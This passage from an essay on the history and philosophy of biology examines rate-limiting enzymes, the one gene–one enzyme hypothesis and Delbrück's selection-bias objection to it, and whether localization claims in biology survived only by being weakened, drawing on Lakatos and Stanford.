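### More enzyme, same flux

In 1989 Ina Schaaff, Jürgen Heinisch and Friedrich Zimmermann tested the rate-limiting idea directly in yeast. They overproduced eight enzymes of the route from glucose to alcohol, including phosphofructokinase, raising their activities to roughly 4 to 14 times normal. The yeast did not make alcohol any faster, even when the researchers overproduced phosphofructokinase together with pyruvate kinase, another popular candidate.

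Feedback is one possible explanation. If extra phosphofructokinase briefly speeds up the pathway, products that inhibit the enzyme accumulate and slow both the old and new enzyme molecules. The flux then returns to roughly what the rest of the cell is using. The inhibition that made phosphofructokinase seem to control the pathway can therefore reduce its control coefficient. The experiment does not rule out phosphofructokinase having some control in other cells or conditions, and some enzymes do have coefficients near one. Glucokinase, for instance, has a great deal of control over how fast liver cells store glucose.

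Experiments that reduce enzyme activity support the same conclusion. Porteous describes how Kacser and Burns combined nuclei from normal and mutant strains of the mould *Neurospora crassa* in the same cells to produce graded amounts of each of four enzymes in the pathway that makes the amino acid arginine. The flux did not fall noticeably until an enzyme had lost more than half its activity, and in some cases not until only about 15 percent remained. In the pipe model, an enzyme whose loss of 85 percent lowers the flux by only 5 percent has a coefficient of about 0.01. Kacser and Burns thought this explained why many mutations are recessive. An organism with one working copy of a gene and half the usual enzyme can have almost the normal flux.

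Evolution experiments show that cells can increase the flux through a pathway by changing several parts of it at once. In *Mutations that improve efficiency of a weak-link enzyme are rare*, *E. coli* depended on an enzyme that was bad at a newly necessary reaction. All eight populations gained extra copies of the gene for this enzyme, as we would expect if it were the bottleneck. But a mutation that improved the enzyme's new activity appeared in only one population. Most of the helpful mutations were elsewhere in the genome. Some increased the amount of the enzyme before the weak step, which pushed more material towards it, while others increased the supply of a substance that a later enzyme needed.

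Biochemists can still study enzymes one at a time. White (2016) argues in *Decomposing complexity* that Bechtel and Richardson overstate the trouble that feedback and nonlinearity cause for this strategy. He thinks the important question is whether a part obeys the same causal laws in isolation as in the pathway, and that pathway parts often do not. HisF is one such part, because it uses a different source of nitrogen when HisH is absent. Enzymes A, B and C, however, behave the same way alone and together. A biochemist could measure each one separately and calculate all three coefficients correctly, but would need the measurements for B and C to know how much control A has.

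The rate-limiting claim has mostly survived only as a label. Textbooks still call phosphofructokinase rate-limiting, often meaning that the cell regulates it or that its reaction is hard to reverse. Both can be true even if adding more of the enzyme doesn't increase flux. The claim could be narrowed from "controls the flux" to "has the largest share of control", but it would then apply only to a particular pathway in a particular state.

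Biochemists could localize catalysis because urease extracted from the bean still splits urea. They could not localize control this way, because an enzyme's control coefficient depends on the rest of the pathway. When A doubles in the example, its coefficient falls from 0.6 to 0.43, and B's rises from 0.3 to 0.43 although B itself has not changed.

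## How did one gene–one enzyme answer the charge of biased evidence?

Kacser and Burns could vary the enzymes of *Neurospora*'s arginine pathway one at a time because geneticists had already matched its steps to genes, using a method that George Beadle and the biochemist Edward Tatum published in 1941. By 1945 Beadle thought the results justified a general rule that the specificity of an enzyme (which substance it acts on, and how) is usually "set by one and only one gene" (quoted in Horowitz 1990, *George Wells Beadle*). Norman Horowitz, who joined Beadle's laboratory in 1942, became the rule's main defender.

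The rule says that each enzyme depends on one gene and that each gene is responsible for one enzyme. Critics objected mainly to the second claim. They suspected that mutating a gene with several functions would kill the mould, so Beadle and Tatum would never see the mutants that contradicted the rule.

### From fly eyes to bread mould

Beadle had the idea of one gene–one enzyme before he began working with the mould. In 1935 he and Boris Ephrussi transplanted the eye buds of fruit-fly larvae into other larvae, where the buds grew into extra eyes. They used two mutant strains, vermilion and cinnabar, which both have bright red eyes because they lack a brown pigment. A vermilion eye in a cinnabar host developed the normal colour, but a cinnabar eye in a vermilion host stayed bright red.

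Beadle and Ephrussi explained the difference with a chain of reactions. A normal fly makes one substance, converts it into a second, and uses the second to make the brown pigment. Vermilion flies cannot make the first substance, and cinnabar flies cannot convert it into the second. A cinnabar host can therefore supply the first substance to a vermilion eye, which converts it into the second and makes the pigment. A vermilion host cannot supply either substance to a cinnabar eye.

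Identifying the two substances took another five years, and a German group finished before Tatum did. Beadle decided to work in the opposite direction, choosing reactions whose chemistry was already known and looking for mutants that could not carry them out. In *Genetic Control of Biochemical Reactions in Neurospora*, Beadle and Tatum (1941) gave a further reason for the change, which was selection bias in earlier work, a charge they had not yet faced themselves. Earlier investigators had mostly been confined to inherited differences that do not kill, and this may have encouraged the belief that genes control only superficial traits.

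### Mutant 299

Their own method had five steps:

1. Expose asexual spores of the mould to X-rays and cross them with a strain of the opposite mating type.
2. Pick out the resulting sexual spores by hand and grow each one on a "complete" medium, which contains yeast extract and supplies as many nutrients as possible.
3. Move a little of each culture to a "minimal" medium of sugar, salts and the vitamin biotin, which is all that normal *Neurospora* needs. A culture that grows on the first medium but not on the second has probably lost the ability to make some nutrient.
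4. Add vitamins and amino acids to the minimal medium separately to find out which one restores growth.
5. Cross the mutant with a normal strain to see how the offspring inherit the defect.

The sexual spores have only one copy of each gene, so a normal copy cannot hide a damaged one. Beadle and Tatum were sure such mutants existed but feared they might be too rare to find. They agreed to test 5,000 spores before giving up, and prepared more than a thousand cultures before testing any, so that a run of early failures would not discourage them. The 299th spore gave a strain that needed vitamin B6. The 1,085th gave one that needed vitamin B1, and a third mutant needed *p*-aminobenzoic acid.

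The cross in the last step shows whether a single gene is responsible. *Neurospora* produces its sexual spores in sacs of eight, all descended from one fertilized nucleus. If the parents differ in one relevant gene, every sac should contain four mutant and four normal spores, which is what Beadle and Tatum found. If two unlinked genes had mutated and either could prevent growth, some sacs would contain six or even eight mutant spores.

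This result shows that damage to one gene caused the defect, but not that the gene has only one job. Beadle and Tatum did not claim this in 1941. They treated a one-to-one relation between genes and reactions as the simple end of a range that might extend to "relations of great complexity".

### The order of the arginine pathway

Adrian Srb and Horowitz provided the best early example of the rule in 1944. Their mutants could not grow without the amino acid arginine, and the defects were in at least seven different genes. Biochemists already suspected that cells make arginine from citrulline, and citrulline from ornithine. Srb and Horowitz gave the mutants each of these substances in turn.

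| Number of genes | Grows with ornithine | Grows with citrulline | Grows with arginine | Where the pathway fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Yes | Yes | Yes | Before ornithine |
| Two | No | Yes | Yes | Between ornithine and citrulline |
| One | No | No | Yes | Between citrulline and arginine |

The reasoning is the same as for the fly eyes. A substance made after the failed step makes up for the failure, while one made before it only gives the mould more material it cannot use. The experiment combines ablation with rescue and also shows the order of the steps, which neither method does alone.

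In *Biochemical Genetics of Neurospora* (1945), Tatum and Beadle set out what else should be true if each gene affects one enzyme. Different genes in the same pathway must affect different reactions, and the substance just before a failed step might build up. Strain 10575 could make the amino acid tryptophan from indole but not from anthranilic acid, and it did accumulate anthranilic acid. But they admitted that such accumulation was the exception, perhaps because the mould soon turned the surplus into something else.

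A few mutants looked like counterexamples. One had a single defective gene but needed two amino acids, isoleucine and valine. Tatum and Beadle suggested that the mould makes both with a common enzyme or from a common precursor, and later work confirmed the shared enzyme. In two other strains, a single mutation seemed to stop the mould from making either half of vitamin B1. Tatum and Beadle had a possible explanation for this too, but they said further study of these strains would be of the utmost importance for the rule.

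### Delbrück's objection

Max Delbrück, a physicist who had turned to genetics, argued that the evidence could not test the rule (Davis, 2007, *Beadle's progeny*). If a gene has two roles, and no nutrient can make up for the loss of one of them, a spore with a mutation in that gene will die on the complete medium in the second step of the method, and nobody will count it. The experimenters will collect genes with a single role that a nutrient can replace, and will conclude that this is how genes work in general.

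An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that half of the genes the mould needs on minimal medium have one function and half have two, and that the complete medium can make up for any given function with probability *p*. A mutant that has lost one function then survives with probability *p*, while a mutant that has lost two survives with probability *p*², because it needs both replaced. Out of a hundred mutants, each in a different gene, the experimenter would expect the following:

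| | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 50 with one lost function | 10 | 40 |
| Survivors among 50 with two lost functions | 2 | 32 |
| Share of survivors with two lost functions | 1 in 6 | 44% |
| Share of all mutants that die unseen | 88% | 28% |

With a poor medium, an experimenter could easily dismiss the two exceptions as oddities and miss that half of all genes contradict the rule, whereas a good medium would make the exceptions impossible to overlook. The experimenter cannot tell from the surviving mutants alone whether the medium is good or poor, because the difference lies in how many others have died.

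The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the share of all genes that have two functions from the share among surviving mutants. If 5 percent of surviving mutants have lost two functions, then about 6 percent of all genes have two functions when *p* is 0.8, but about 21 percent when *p* is 0.2. The evidence is therefore still useful despite Delbrück's objection, but somebody had to measure how many mutants were lost before drawing conclusions from the survivors.

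### Mutants that survive in the cool

Work on mutant 299 led to a way to do this. According to Horowitz, in *Fifty Years Ago*, a group at the drug company Merck asked Beadle for a culture of the mutant and found that it could grow without vitamin B6 if the medium was slightly less acidic than usual. Beadle's group discussed whether other conditions might affect mutants similarly. They began testing strains at 35°C as well as the usual 25°C, and soon found some that needed a supplement only at the higher temperature.

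Horowitz saw that such temperature-sensitive mutants could answer Delbrück's objection. At low temperatures the gene still works, so the strain survives even if no supplement could replace what the gene does. The experimenter can keep a healthy stock, warm a sample, and see whether it grows on complete medium. If it grows, Beadle and Tatum's method could have found an ordinary mutant in the same gene, and if it doesn't, the gene is one of those their method missed.

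Horowitz had a couple of dozen such mutants of *Neurospora*. He and Urs Leupold then extended the test to *E. coli* and published their case in 1951. Owen (2009) reports in *Norman Harold Horowitz* that the two isolated 161 mutants that grew on minimal medium at 25°C but not at 40°C. The complete medium failed to rescue 23 percent of them, about 37 mutants.

So the losses were fairly small, as in the right-hand column of the invented case. If half the genes had two functions and 23 percent of the mutants died undetected, *p* would be about 0.84, and about 46 percent of the survivors should have lost two functions. But many of the temperature-sensitive mutants grew when given a single vitamin or amino acid, and Davis says their requirements did not differ fundamentally from those of ordinary mutants.

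If the 161 mutants were a fair sample, the 23 percent is also an upper limit on how many genes with several functions could be among the losses. The real number could be much lower, because a gene with only one function can also be impossible to replace, for example if its product is too large to enter the cell from the medium.

This persuaded few people. Horowitz and Leupold's paper appeared in the proceedings of the 1951 symposium at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory near New York where geneticists met every summer. Beadle wrote in 1966 that, after reading the volume, he thought he could count the supporters of one gene–one enzyme on one hand, with a couple of fingers to spare. Those three or so presumably included Horowitz and Beadle himself.

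### A much larger estimate

In 1953 Kimball Atwood and Fumio Mukai published a far higher estimate of the losses in *Neurospora*. Instead of using temperature, they kept two kinds of nuclei in the same cells, as Kacser and Burns did later, so that a nucleus with a lethal mutation could survive on what the other nuclei provided. They then estimated how many of the lethal mutations a complete medium could not compensate for.

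Atwood and Mukai explained the disagreement by proposing that some genes control only indispensable functions and never produce temperature-sensitive versions. Horowitz and Leupold's method would miss every such gene, so Delbrück's objection would also apply to the experiment that was supposed to answer it.

In *Irreparable mutants in Neurospora*, Horowitz replied that about 85 percent of the mould's genes would have to belong to the proposed class to account for the discrepancy. He found this implausible and suspected the test conditions instead. The nuclei in Atwood and Mukai's experiment already carried two other mutations, one that upset the mould's normal threadlike growth and one that created a need for the amino acid methionine. Atwood and Mukai had also counted colonies on a medium containing sorbose, a sugar that makes *Neurospora* grow in small, compact colonies. A new mutation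 that was harmless or repairable in a healthy strain might well be fatal when combined with the other mutations and the sorbose. Horowitz proposed moving the new mutations into a normal background and testing them on ordinary complete medium. If he was right, about half of the supposedly irreparable mutants would recover.

These two figures are enough to work out roughly what the two methods had found in *Neurospora*. Let *h* be the irreparable share according to the temperature method and *L* the share according to Atwood and Mukai. If 85 percent of genes belong to a class that the temperature method cannot detect, then

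*L* = 0.85 + 0.15*h*

If half of Atwood and Mukai's irreparable mutants are really reparable, and this removes the whole disagreement, then *L* = 2*h*. Solving the two equations gives *h* as about 46 percent and *L* as about 92 percent.

So even if Horowitz was right about the test conditions, Beadle and Tatum could not detect nearly half of the relevant mutations in *Neurospora*. Horowitz and Leupold's figure of 23 percent, from *E. coli*, understates the problem in the mould on which the rule was based.

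### Counting genes instead of mutants

Geneticists can now avoid part of this dispute by deleting genes one at a time. In 2006 a Japanese and American team reported trying to delete each of 4,288 *E. coli* genes in bacteria grown on a rich medium. The team failed with 303, about 7 percent, which are probably essential. In baker's yeast, a fungus like *Neurospora*, nearly a fifth of the genes are essential in this sense.

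These percentages seem to favour Horowitz because they are shares of all genes, including the many that a cell can do without on any ordinary medium. Delbrück's objection concerns only the genes that a cell needs on minimal medium. Roughly a hundred of the *E. coli* deletion strains grow on the rich medium but not on sugar and salts, so the bacterium needs about 400 genes on minimal medium. Feeding cannot make up for the loss of about three quarters of them.

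This is far more than 23 percent. One likely reason is that Horowitz and Leupold counted mutants rather than genes. If some genes produce temperature-sensitive versions more readily than others, a few genes can supply a large share of the mutants. Atwood and Mukai seem to have been right that Beadle and Tatum's method missed most of the genes an organism cannot live without, though they may have been wrong that a class of genes never produces temperature-sensitive versions.

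The formulas from the invented case show how much this weakens the argument. Each row below uses one estimate of the losses and again assumes that half of the needed genes have two functions.

| Estimate | Mutants that die unseen | Expected share of survivors with two lost functions |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, temperature-sensitive mutants | 23% | 46% |
| *Neurospora*, temperature-sensitive mutants (worked out from Horowitz's reply) | 46% | 40% |
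| *E. coli*, gene deletions | About 75% | 27% |
| *Neurospora*, Atwood and Mukai (worked out the same way) | 92% | 12% |

Even with losses of 75 percent, more than a quarter of the surviving mutants should have needed two unrelated supplements, but Tatum and Beadle knew of only a few that did. If half the genes had two functions, this would be easy to overlook only if Atwood and Mukai's figure were right. The answer to Delbrück is therefore more secure than the measurement it relied on.

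But it depends on two assumptions. The first is that a gene's functions are independent, so that genes with two functions are not especially likely to have one that nothing can replace. The second is that Beadle's group recorded awkward mutants as carefully as convenient ones. Davis, who joined the group at the California Institute of Technology in 1958, writes that a great many problematic mutants had accumulated by the 1951 test, and that researchers had ignored them in favour of the easy ones. Owen adds that Horowitz regarded people who doubted the rule as hostile.

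Most of the genes whose loss feeding cannot make up for are also not evidence for Delbrück's alternative. Many of them help to copy DNA or build ribosomes, the particles in which cells make proteins. Feeding cannot supply a cell with ribosomes, even if each gene's contribution to them is simple.

### What growth tests cannot show

Some exceptions had survived all along, but the experimenters had misread them. Davis's first project in Beadle's old group was on the *Neurospora* gene *pyr-3*. Mutants in this gene need pyrimidines, building blocks of DNA and RNA. A single supplement cures them, so by the usual test they have lost a single function.

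Davis found that one of these mutants, *pyr-3d*, lacked the first enzyme that the mould uses only for making pyrimidines. Others, such as *pyr-3a*, had normal or increased amounts of it but still needed pyrimidines. When a cell contained nuclei of both types, each could supply what the other lacked. The gene apparently had a second function, which Davis eventually identified. *Pyr-3a* mutants lack the enzyme that makes carbamyl phosphate, one of the ingredients for the first enzyme's reaction.

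In 1970 his colleague Larry Williams showed that the two enzyme activities stay together during purification, which suggested that they belong to one protein. In the same year Alan Radford found that mutations that abolish only one activity tend to lie towards one end of the *pyr-3* gene or the other, so this one gene encodes two enzymes.

Delbrück had worried about genes that would be missing from the sample. *Pyr-3* was in the sample, but its two functions contribute to the same end product, so one supplement makes up for the loss of both. A growth test shows how many nutrients a mutant needs, which equals the number of enzymes it has lost only if those enzymes contribute to different end products. Horowitz and Leupold's test has the same limitation, because they too judged mutants by what restored their growth.

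Srb and Horowitz's showpiece contained a related mistake. Two of their seven genes, now called *arg-2* and *arg-3*, seemed to act between ornithine and citrulline. Tatum and Beadle had accounted for this by pointing out that the conversion might take two steps, one for each gene. But when Davis tested the mutants, he found plenty of the enzyme that converts ornithine into citrulline. The mutants could not use ornithine because they lacked the reaction's other ingredient, again carbamyl phosphate. *Neurospora* makes a separate supply of carbamyl phosphate for arginine, using an enzyme that consists of two different proteins. *Arg-2* is responsible for one protein and *arg-3* for the other, so this one enzyme requires two genes.

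The gene for the converting enzyme itself, *arg-12*, had escaped notice for another reason. Mary Mitchell had found a mutation in it in 1948, but only because it eliminated the need for pyrimidines in *pyr-3a* mutants. On its own, the mutation seemed to have no effect. Davis discovered that it removes 97 percent of the enzyme, and that the remaining 3 percent makes enough arginine for normal growth. This agrees with Kacser and Burns's finding that a pathway can tolerate a large loss of one enzyme. It also means that Beadle and Tatum's method missed some mutants that grew normally, in addition to those that died.

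The order of the pathway still holds. Citrulline comes after ornithine, and mutants in *arg-2* and *arg-3* fail between the two. Srb and Horowitz located the failures correctly, but they could not tell from growth alone which enzyme was missing.

### From enzymes to chains

Gene maps gave better support to the first half of the rule, that each enzyme depends on one gene. If several scattered genes determined an enzyme's specificity, mutations that destroy the enzyme should turn up in several places on the chromosomes. Bonner, a member of Beadle's group, found that mutations affecting one enzyme lie in the same small segment of genetic material (Chrispeels, *David Mahlon Bonner*). In his Nobel lecture, Beadle cited several such cases, including one from the geneticist Charles Yanofsky, as strong support for the stricter form of the rule.

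But *arg-2* and *arg-3* show that the first half also has exceptions, and by 1958 there was a famous one. Haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, is not an enzyme, but in 1945 Beadle had expressly extended his rule to other "unique proteins". Geneticists found that haemoglobin depends on two genes, because each molecule consists of four chains of amino acids, two of one kind and two of another, and each kind has its own gene. In 1957 Vernon Ingram showed that the haemoglobin of people with sickle-cell disease differs from normal haemoglobin by a single amino acid, in only one of the two kinds of chain. A chain of amino acids is called a polypeptide, and the rule became "one gene–one polypeptide".

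One gene–one polypeptide accounts for *arg-2* and *arg-3*, which each encode one chain. It also accounts for *pyr-3*, a single gene for one long chain that carries out two reactions. But the rule no longer limits what a chain can do. The moonlighting proteins of the previous section, which have a second function besides catalysis, are therefore consistent with it, although they contradict one gene–one enzyme in its strict form.

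In 1964 Yanofsky and his colleagues mapped a series of mutations along one gene in *E. coli* and identified the amino acid that each one changed in the protein. The changes came in the same order as the mutations, and mutations that were further apart generally changed amino acids that were further apart. This correspondence is called colinearity. Yanofsky's mutants came from growth tests too, so he could not have used them to work out how many functions a typical gene has. But he was asking how positions in a gene correspond to positions in its protein, and missing the mutants that died was unlikely to have affected the answer.

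Biologists resolved Delbrück's difficulty when they worked out the genetic code and learned to read DNA, because they could then predict the amino acid chain a gene specifies without making a mutant and keeping it alive. Horowitz (1995), in *One-gene-one-enzyme*, took the lasting discovery to be that genes consist of instructions for making proteins. But Davis says that by 1958, or even by 1948, the old formula was simply "the name of a research program". It is debatable whether the later versions are still Beadle's claim, but by the grades used here the claim has at least narrowed, from an enzyme with its function to a chain of amino acids.

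The idea that each gene makes one chain has also needed qualifying. In 1977 the laboratories of Phillip Sharp and Richard Roberts discovered splicing. Cells copy a gene into RNA, and in animals and plants they often cut pieces out of the copy and join the rest before using it to make a protein. By keeping different pieces, a cell can make different chains from one gene. In humans, for example, the thyroid makes the hormone calcitonin from the same gene that nerve cells use to make a different signalling molecule.

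Other genes do not specify an amino acid chain, because their RNA is the finished product. They include the genes for transfer RNA, which carries amino acids to the ribosome, and for ribosomal RNA, which makes up much of the ribosome. Beadle and Tatum could hardly have found the ribosomal RNA genes by their method. *Neurospora* has many copies of these genes, so damage to one copy makes little difference, and a spore that lost them all would die even on the complete medium.

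## Did these claims survive only by being weakened?

Biologists replaced "enzyme" with "polypeptide" in the one gene–one enzyme claim, and they found exceptions to both "one gene" and "one polypeptide". The other three claims changed about as much.

| Claim | As first stated | As held now | What researchers gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor cortex | Nearly half of each hemisphere is directly connected with movement, and muscle groups have separate centres | In apes and humans, one fold of cortex and its border help to control movement, together with deeper parts of the brain and the spinal cord | The size of the region, the sharp separation of centres, and the idea that mental functions enter matter at such places |
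| Hormones | A gland controls a distant function by releasing a substance into the blood | Particular cells release the substance, and other glands and nerves share the control | Control by one gland alone |
| Enzymes | Each reaction has its own enzyme, which fits one substrate as a lock fits a key | For a great many reactions, one protein or a small group does nearly all the catalysis under ordinary conditions | The belief that the enzyme does nothing else and that nothing else could do its job |
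| Genes | One gene sets the specificity of each enzyme, and each gene sets one enzyme | Many genes specify chains of amino acids, often more than one chain per gene | The enzyme as the unit, the one-to-one count, and the belief that every gene specifies a protein |

The last column consists mostly of words like "only", "every" and "alone". Researchers kept the claim that a part has a certain effect, and dropped the claim that no other part has that effect or that the part has no other effect. A claim without those words is harder to refute, so a sceptic might not be impressed that it lasted.

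### The sceptic's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Researchers revised each of the four claims when they met exceptions.
2. The revisions removed the exceptions from what the claim covered.
3. A claim that its defenders can always revise in this way cannot fail.

If all three are true, the survival of these claims is no evidence that they were right.

Researchers revised all four claims, but each was made up of smaller claims, some of which never needed revising. For example, electrical stimulation of the cortex can cause movement, and the pancreas releases a substance that the body needs to use sugar.

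Some of the revisions only removed exceptions, while others also explained them. Saying that loss of the motor cortex paralyses monkeys but not dogs only excludes Goltz's dog from the claim. The change from "one gene, one enzyme" to "one gene, one polypeptide" did more. An enzyme that needed two genes was an exception to the old rule, but under the new rule we should expect this whenever an enzyme consists of two different chains.

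The third premise is the weakest. Anyone can rescue a claim by weakening it. Ferrier's admirers could have said that the angular gyrus contributes to vision somehow, and Brown-Séquard's could have said that his extract works in men who expect it to. Physiologists dropped both claims anyway, so a claim doesn't survive just because someone could weaken it. The sceptic has to show that the revisions scientists accepted were no better than the ones they could have made but didn't.

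### Lakatos's test

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell good revisions from bad ones. Karl Popper had earlier set a stricter standard, by which a theory is scientific only if its supporters say in advance what observation would make them abandon it. Delbrück applied a similar standard when he complained that Beadle and Tatum's methods could not falsify their theory. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) objected that scientists do not behave this way even when they are doing good science. Newton's theory could not properly explain the moon's motion when he published it, but astronomers kept the theory and worked on explaining the motion.

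Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes. A programme is a series of theories that share a "hard core", surrounded by a "protective belt" of further assumptions that scientists adjust when a prediction fails. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, a programme is progressive if each new version predicts facts that the previous one did not and some of those predictions turn out to be true. A degenerating programme only accommodates facts already known.

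Among revisions of one gene–one enzyme, Davis's own best passes this test. Two sets of *Neurospora* mutants puzzled him. Both had working enzymes for using carbamyl phosphate, an ingredient of arginine and pyrimidines, but *pyr-3a* mutants still needed pyrimidines, and *arg-2* and *arg-3* mutants still needed arginine. Oddly, *pyr-3a* mutants no longer needed pyrimidines if a second mutation stopped the arginine pathway from using carbamyl phosphate, and *arg-2* and *arg-3* mutants no longer needed arginine if a second mutation stopped the pyrimidine pathway from using it.

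In 1961 Davis proposed that the mould makes carbamyl phosphate with two enzymes, one for each pathway, and that each set of mutants lacks one of them. Normally the two supplies stay separate, but when one pathway cannot use its supply, the surplus enters the other. He had no direct biochemical evidence, and he recalls that both geneticists and biochemists would have found the model laughable. It also broke the one-to-one rule twice, by giving *pyr-3* two enzyme activities and by making *arg-2* and *arg-3* share one.

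But the model predicted a second enzyme that nobody had yet found in the mould, and predicted that *pyr-3a* mutants would lack it. Two laboratories detected the enzyme in 1967, and in 1970 Williams and Davis showed that those mutants lacked it. The model also required a barrier between the two supplies. Davis's laboratory found that the arginine enzymes that make and use carbamyl phosphate are inside mitochondria, which have their own membrane. The laboratory also placed the pyrimidine enzymes in the nucleus. Later work on yeast suggests this was a mistake, but the mitochondrial membrane would be a sufficient barrier by itself.

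Some revisions to the other claims were progressive too. Control by the hypothalamus implied that a pituitary graft would work only in certain places, and the rings around the hand area implied two peaks of activity when someone moves a shoulder. Both predictions held, though only two people took part in the second test.

Others fail the test or barely pass. When physiologists conceded that nerves also stimulate the pancreas, they were accommodating what Pavlov already knew. Excluding genes whose RNA is the finished product only tidies up the rule about proteins. The worst case is the "rate-limiting" enzyme. Some people now use the phrase to mean that the cell regulates the enzyme, which keeps the phrase but gives up its prediction that more enzyme means more flux. The restriction about dogs falls in between. It began as a way to reconcile two demonstrations, but anatomists later found a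 relevant difference in where the corticospinal fibres end.

Lakatos set no deadline for a research programme to become progressive. He thought it might take decades, and that it was not dishonest to stick with a degenerating programme as long as its record stayed public. We can therefore use his test to credit a revision that has led to new facts, but hardly to reject a recent one that hasn't.

### The name of a research program

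Davis's remark that one gene–one enzyme had become merely the name of a research program seems to support the view that the claim survived only by being weakened. He says the program was so productive that nobody seemed to care whether people affirmed, modified or abandoned the motto. Horowitz, by contrast, wrote in 1991 that the evidence for a one-to-one relation between genes and enzymes had become "clear, abundant, and undeniable". In a parenthesis, he mentioned the changes from enzymes to proteins and then to polypeptides.

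Davis's dates are a bit hard to accept. He says the motto no longer needed resolute defence "even by 1948", but Horowitz and Leupold were still defending it resolutely in 1951. His description probably fits 1958, when he joined the group, better than it fits the decade before.

Lakatos saw research programmes as the normal form of good science, so calling a claim one doesn't demote it. But he also expected scientists to protect a programme's hard core, so if nobody minded losing the motto, it can't have been the core. In Davis's portrait, Beadle cared more about the idea that genes have fundamental roles in the cell and that researchers can use mutations to dissect any biological sequence. That idea has fared very well, but it is so broad that it hardly localizes anything.

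Horowitz's core is more definite, though it could mean two things. One is the one-to-one count, which did not hold because of *pyr-3* and splicing. The other is the idea that a gene directly determines a protein, which became stronger over time. Lederberg's *Comments on Gene-Enzyme Relationship* quotes a warning from the geneticist Hermann Muller that a missing enzyme does not prove that the gene produced it directly. A changed gene might instead lead, through several steps, to an acid that destroys the enzyme. Growth tests on mutants could not rule this out, but the later discovery that a gene specifies the order of amino acids in a chain ruled it out as a general account. That is a much stronger claim than Beadle made in 1945, and Horowitz had this later version in mind when he agreed with a textbook that called it "probably the most important discovery ever made in biology".

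Biologists weakened the rule about how many enzymes correspond to a gene, but strengthened the account of what the gene does. The sceptic's argument can't account for the second change, because it depends on every revision being a weakening.

### Picking out the part that worked

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about science in general. Nineteenth-century physicists predicted the behaviour of light very well while believing that it travels through an invisible medium, the ether, which does not exist. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos argue that the calculations about light did not depend on the ether, and that the parts of a theory responsible for its successes tend to be kept when theories change.

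Srb and Horowitz's arginine experiment fits this view. To conclude that ornithine comes before citrulline, they had to assume that each mutation blocks the pathway at one point. They did not need the assumptions biologists later dropped, that the gene has no other function and that one gene is enough for a whole enzyme.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford objects that we can identify the parts responsible for an old theory's success only in hindsight. We use today's biology to decide which parts of the theory were true, then use it again to decide which parts made the theory succeed, so the two answers are bound to agree. Scientists at the time could not have made the same selection. James Clerk Maxwell, for example, who worked out that light is an electromagnetic wave, thought such waves needed a medium.

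Fritsch and Hitzig's paper partly supports Stanford's view. They carefully separated what they had established from what they thought likely, yet they were certain that nearly half of the hemispheres is motor. They also wrote that "certainly" some mental functions need centres in order to enter matter. Their confidence in 1870 would have been a rather poor predictor of which claims would last.

Their experiments were a better guide. They had moved a dog's leg again and again by stimulating one spot, and a different result would have refuted their claim. None of their experiments could have shown whether a soul enters the cortex, and they never tested an ape or a human, in which later work narrowed the motor area. This answers Stanford only in part, because a careful reader in 1870 could have seen which claims the experiments had tested but not which of the tested claims would need narrowing.

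### Two holist objections

Some critics think functions belong to whole systems, so the revisions did not go far enough. The American cell biologist E. B. Wilson wrote in 1925 that an egg is a reaction system and that the "whole germinal complex" contributes directly or indirectly to every trait. The geneticist Alfred Sturtevant told Horowitz that Wilson's position was influential among colleagues, who tended to think development was too complex for any simple theory of gene action. Horowitz called Wilson's statement correct in an obvious and not very interesting sense, but altogether wrong in a more important one.

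A mould that cannot make arginine illustrates both senses. Without arginine it does not grow, so the damaged gene contributes to every character the mould would have had. But adding arginine restores growth, while adding tryptophan does not. Wilson's statement does not explain this difference.

However, Horowitz was too dismissive about characters that are quantities, such as flux, where the whole system's contribution was the interesting part. Kacser and Burns showed that the enzymes of a pathway can share control of flux in measurable proportions, which undermined the search for a single controlling enzyme.

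Silberstein and Chemero define mechanistic explanation by localization and decomposition, so their objection from systems neuroscience applies to more than any single localization claim. In the follow-up chapter, Silberstein argues that philosophers who favour mechanisms face a dilemma. If they insist on localization and decomposition, their account is false of many complex biological systems. If they drop that requirement, "mechanism" becomes so broad that it hardly differs from any other causal or dynamical explanation. This is much like the sceptic's complaint that localization claims survived only by being weakened, applied to a philosophy of science.

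Ylikoski has two replies to the idea that the brain cannot be decomposed. The first is that existing evidence already contradicts the extreme form of this idea. The second is that nobody really knows how to study such a system. The second reply is a good reason to try localization first, but it is not evidence about how brains work. Silberstein and Chemero would also dispute it, because they believe neuroscientists already have explanations that don't rely on decomposition.

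The four claims do not depend on whether the parts they locate can be decomposed further, because a part that can't be decomposed can still have a location. For example, Georgopoulos could read the direction of a monkey's reach only from many cells together, but all of those cells were in the motor cortex.

### Where, but not how

The sceptic still has one good point, which is that some of these claims probably lasted so long because they left the harder question open. Bechtel and Richardson observe that a successful direct localization tells us where something happens, not how, and such a claim gives later discoveries little to contradict. Minkowski was right about the pancreas without knowing whether it added something to the blood or removed something from it. Neuroscientists have disagreed since the 1960s about what cells in the motor cortex encode, but none of their answers has required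 revising the location of the motor cortex.

Knowing where a function is located can still be very useful. Because of Minkowski's operation, everyone who tried to make an extract over the next thirty years knew which organ to start from, and in 1922 the Toronto doctors could treat Leonard Thompson without knowing how insulin acts on a cell.

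## What did the successes have that the failures lacked?

Minkowski's operation correctly directed later researchers to the pancreas, while Gall's theory of 27 organs of the mind led his followers to spend decades examining skulls by touch. To see what made the difference, we can compare the evidence people had for the four lasting claims and for four that did not last, before anyone knew which would last.

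### Four failures

Gall's theory began with his rivals at school. According to W. W. Norton's *Franz Josef Gall*, they had good verbal memories and protruding eyes, so he placed an organ of verbal memory in the frontal lobes just behind the eyes. He located other faculties similarly, by looking for bumps on the skulls of people with a marked talent or vice. But the skull does not follow the shape of the brain closely enough for this method to work, and a larger patch of cortex does not mean a stronger faculty.

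In 1897 Eduard Buchner ground brewer's yeast with sand, pressed out the juice and added sugar, and the mixture gave off carbon dioxide for days. In *Alcoholic Fermentation Without Yeast Cells*, he attributed this to a single dissolved substance, "undoubtedly a protein", which he named zymase. In 1906 Arthur Harden and William Young separated yeast juice into two portions with a gelatine filter and found that neither fermented sugar until they were mixed again. Fermentation turned out to need a dozen enzymes and several smaller helper molecules.

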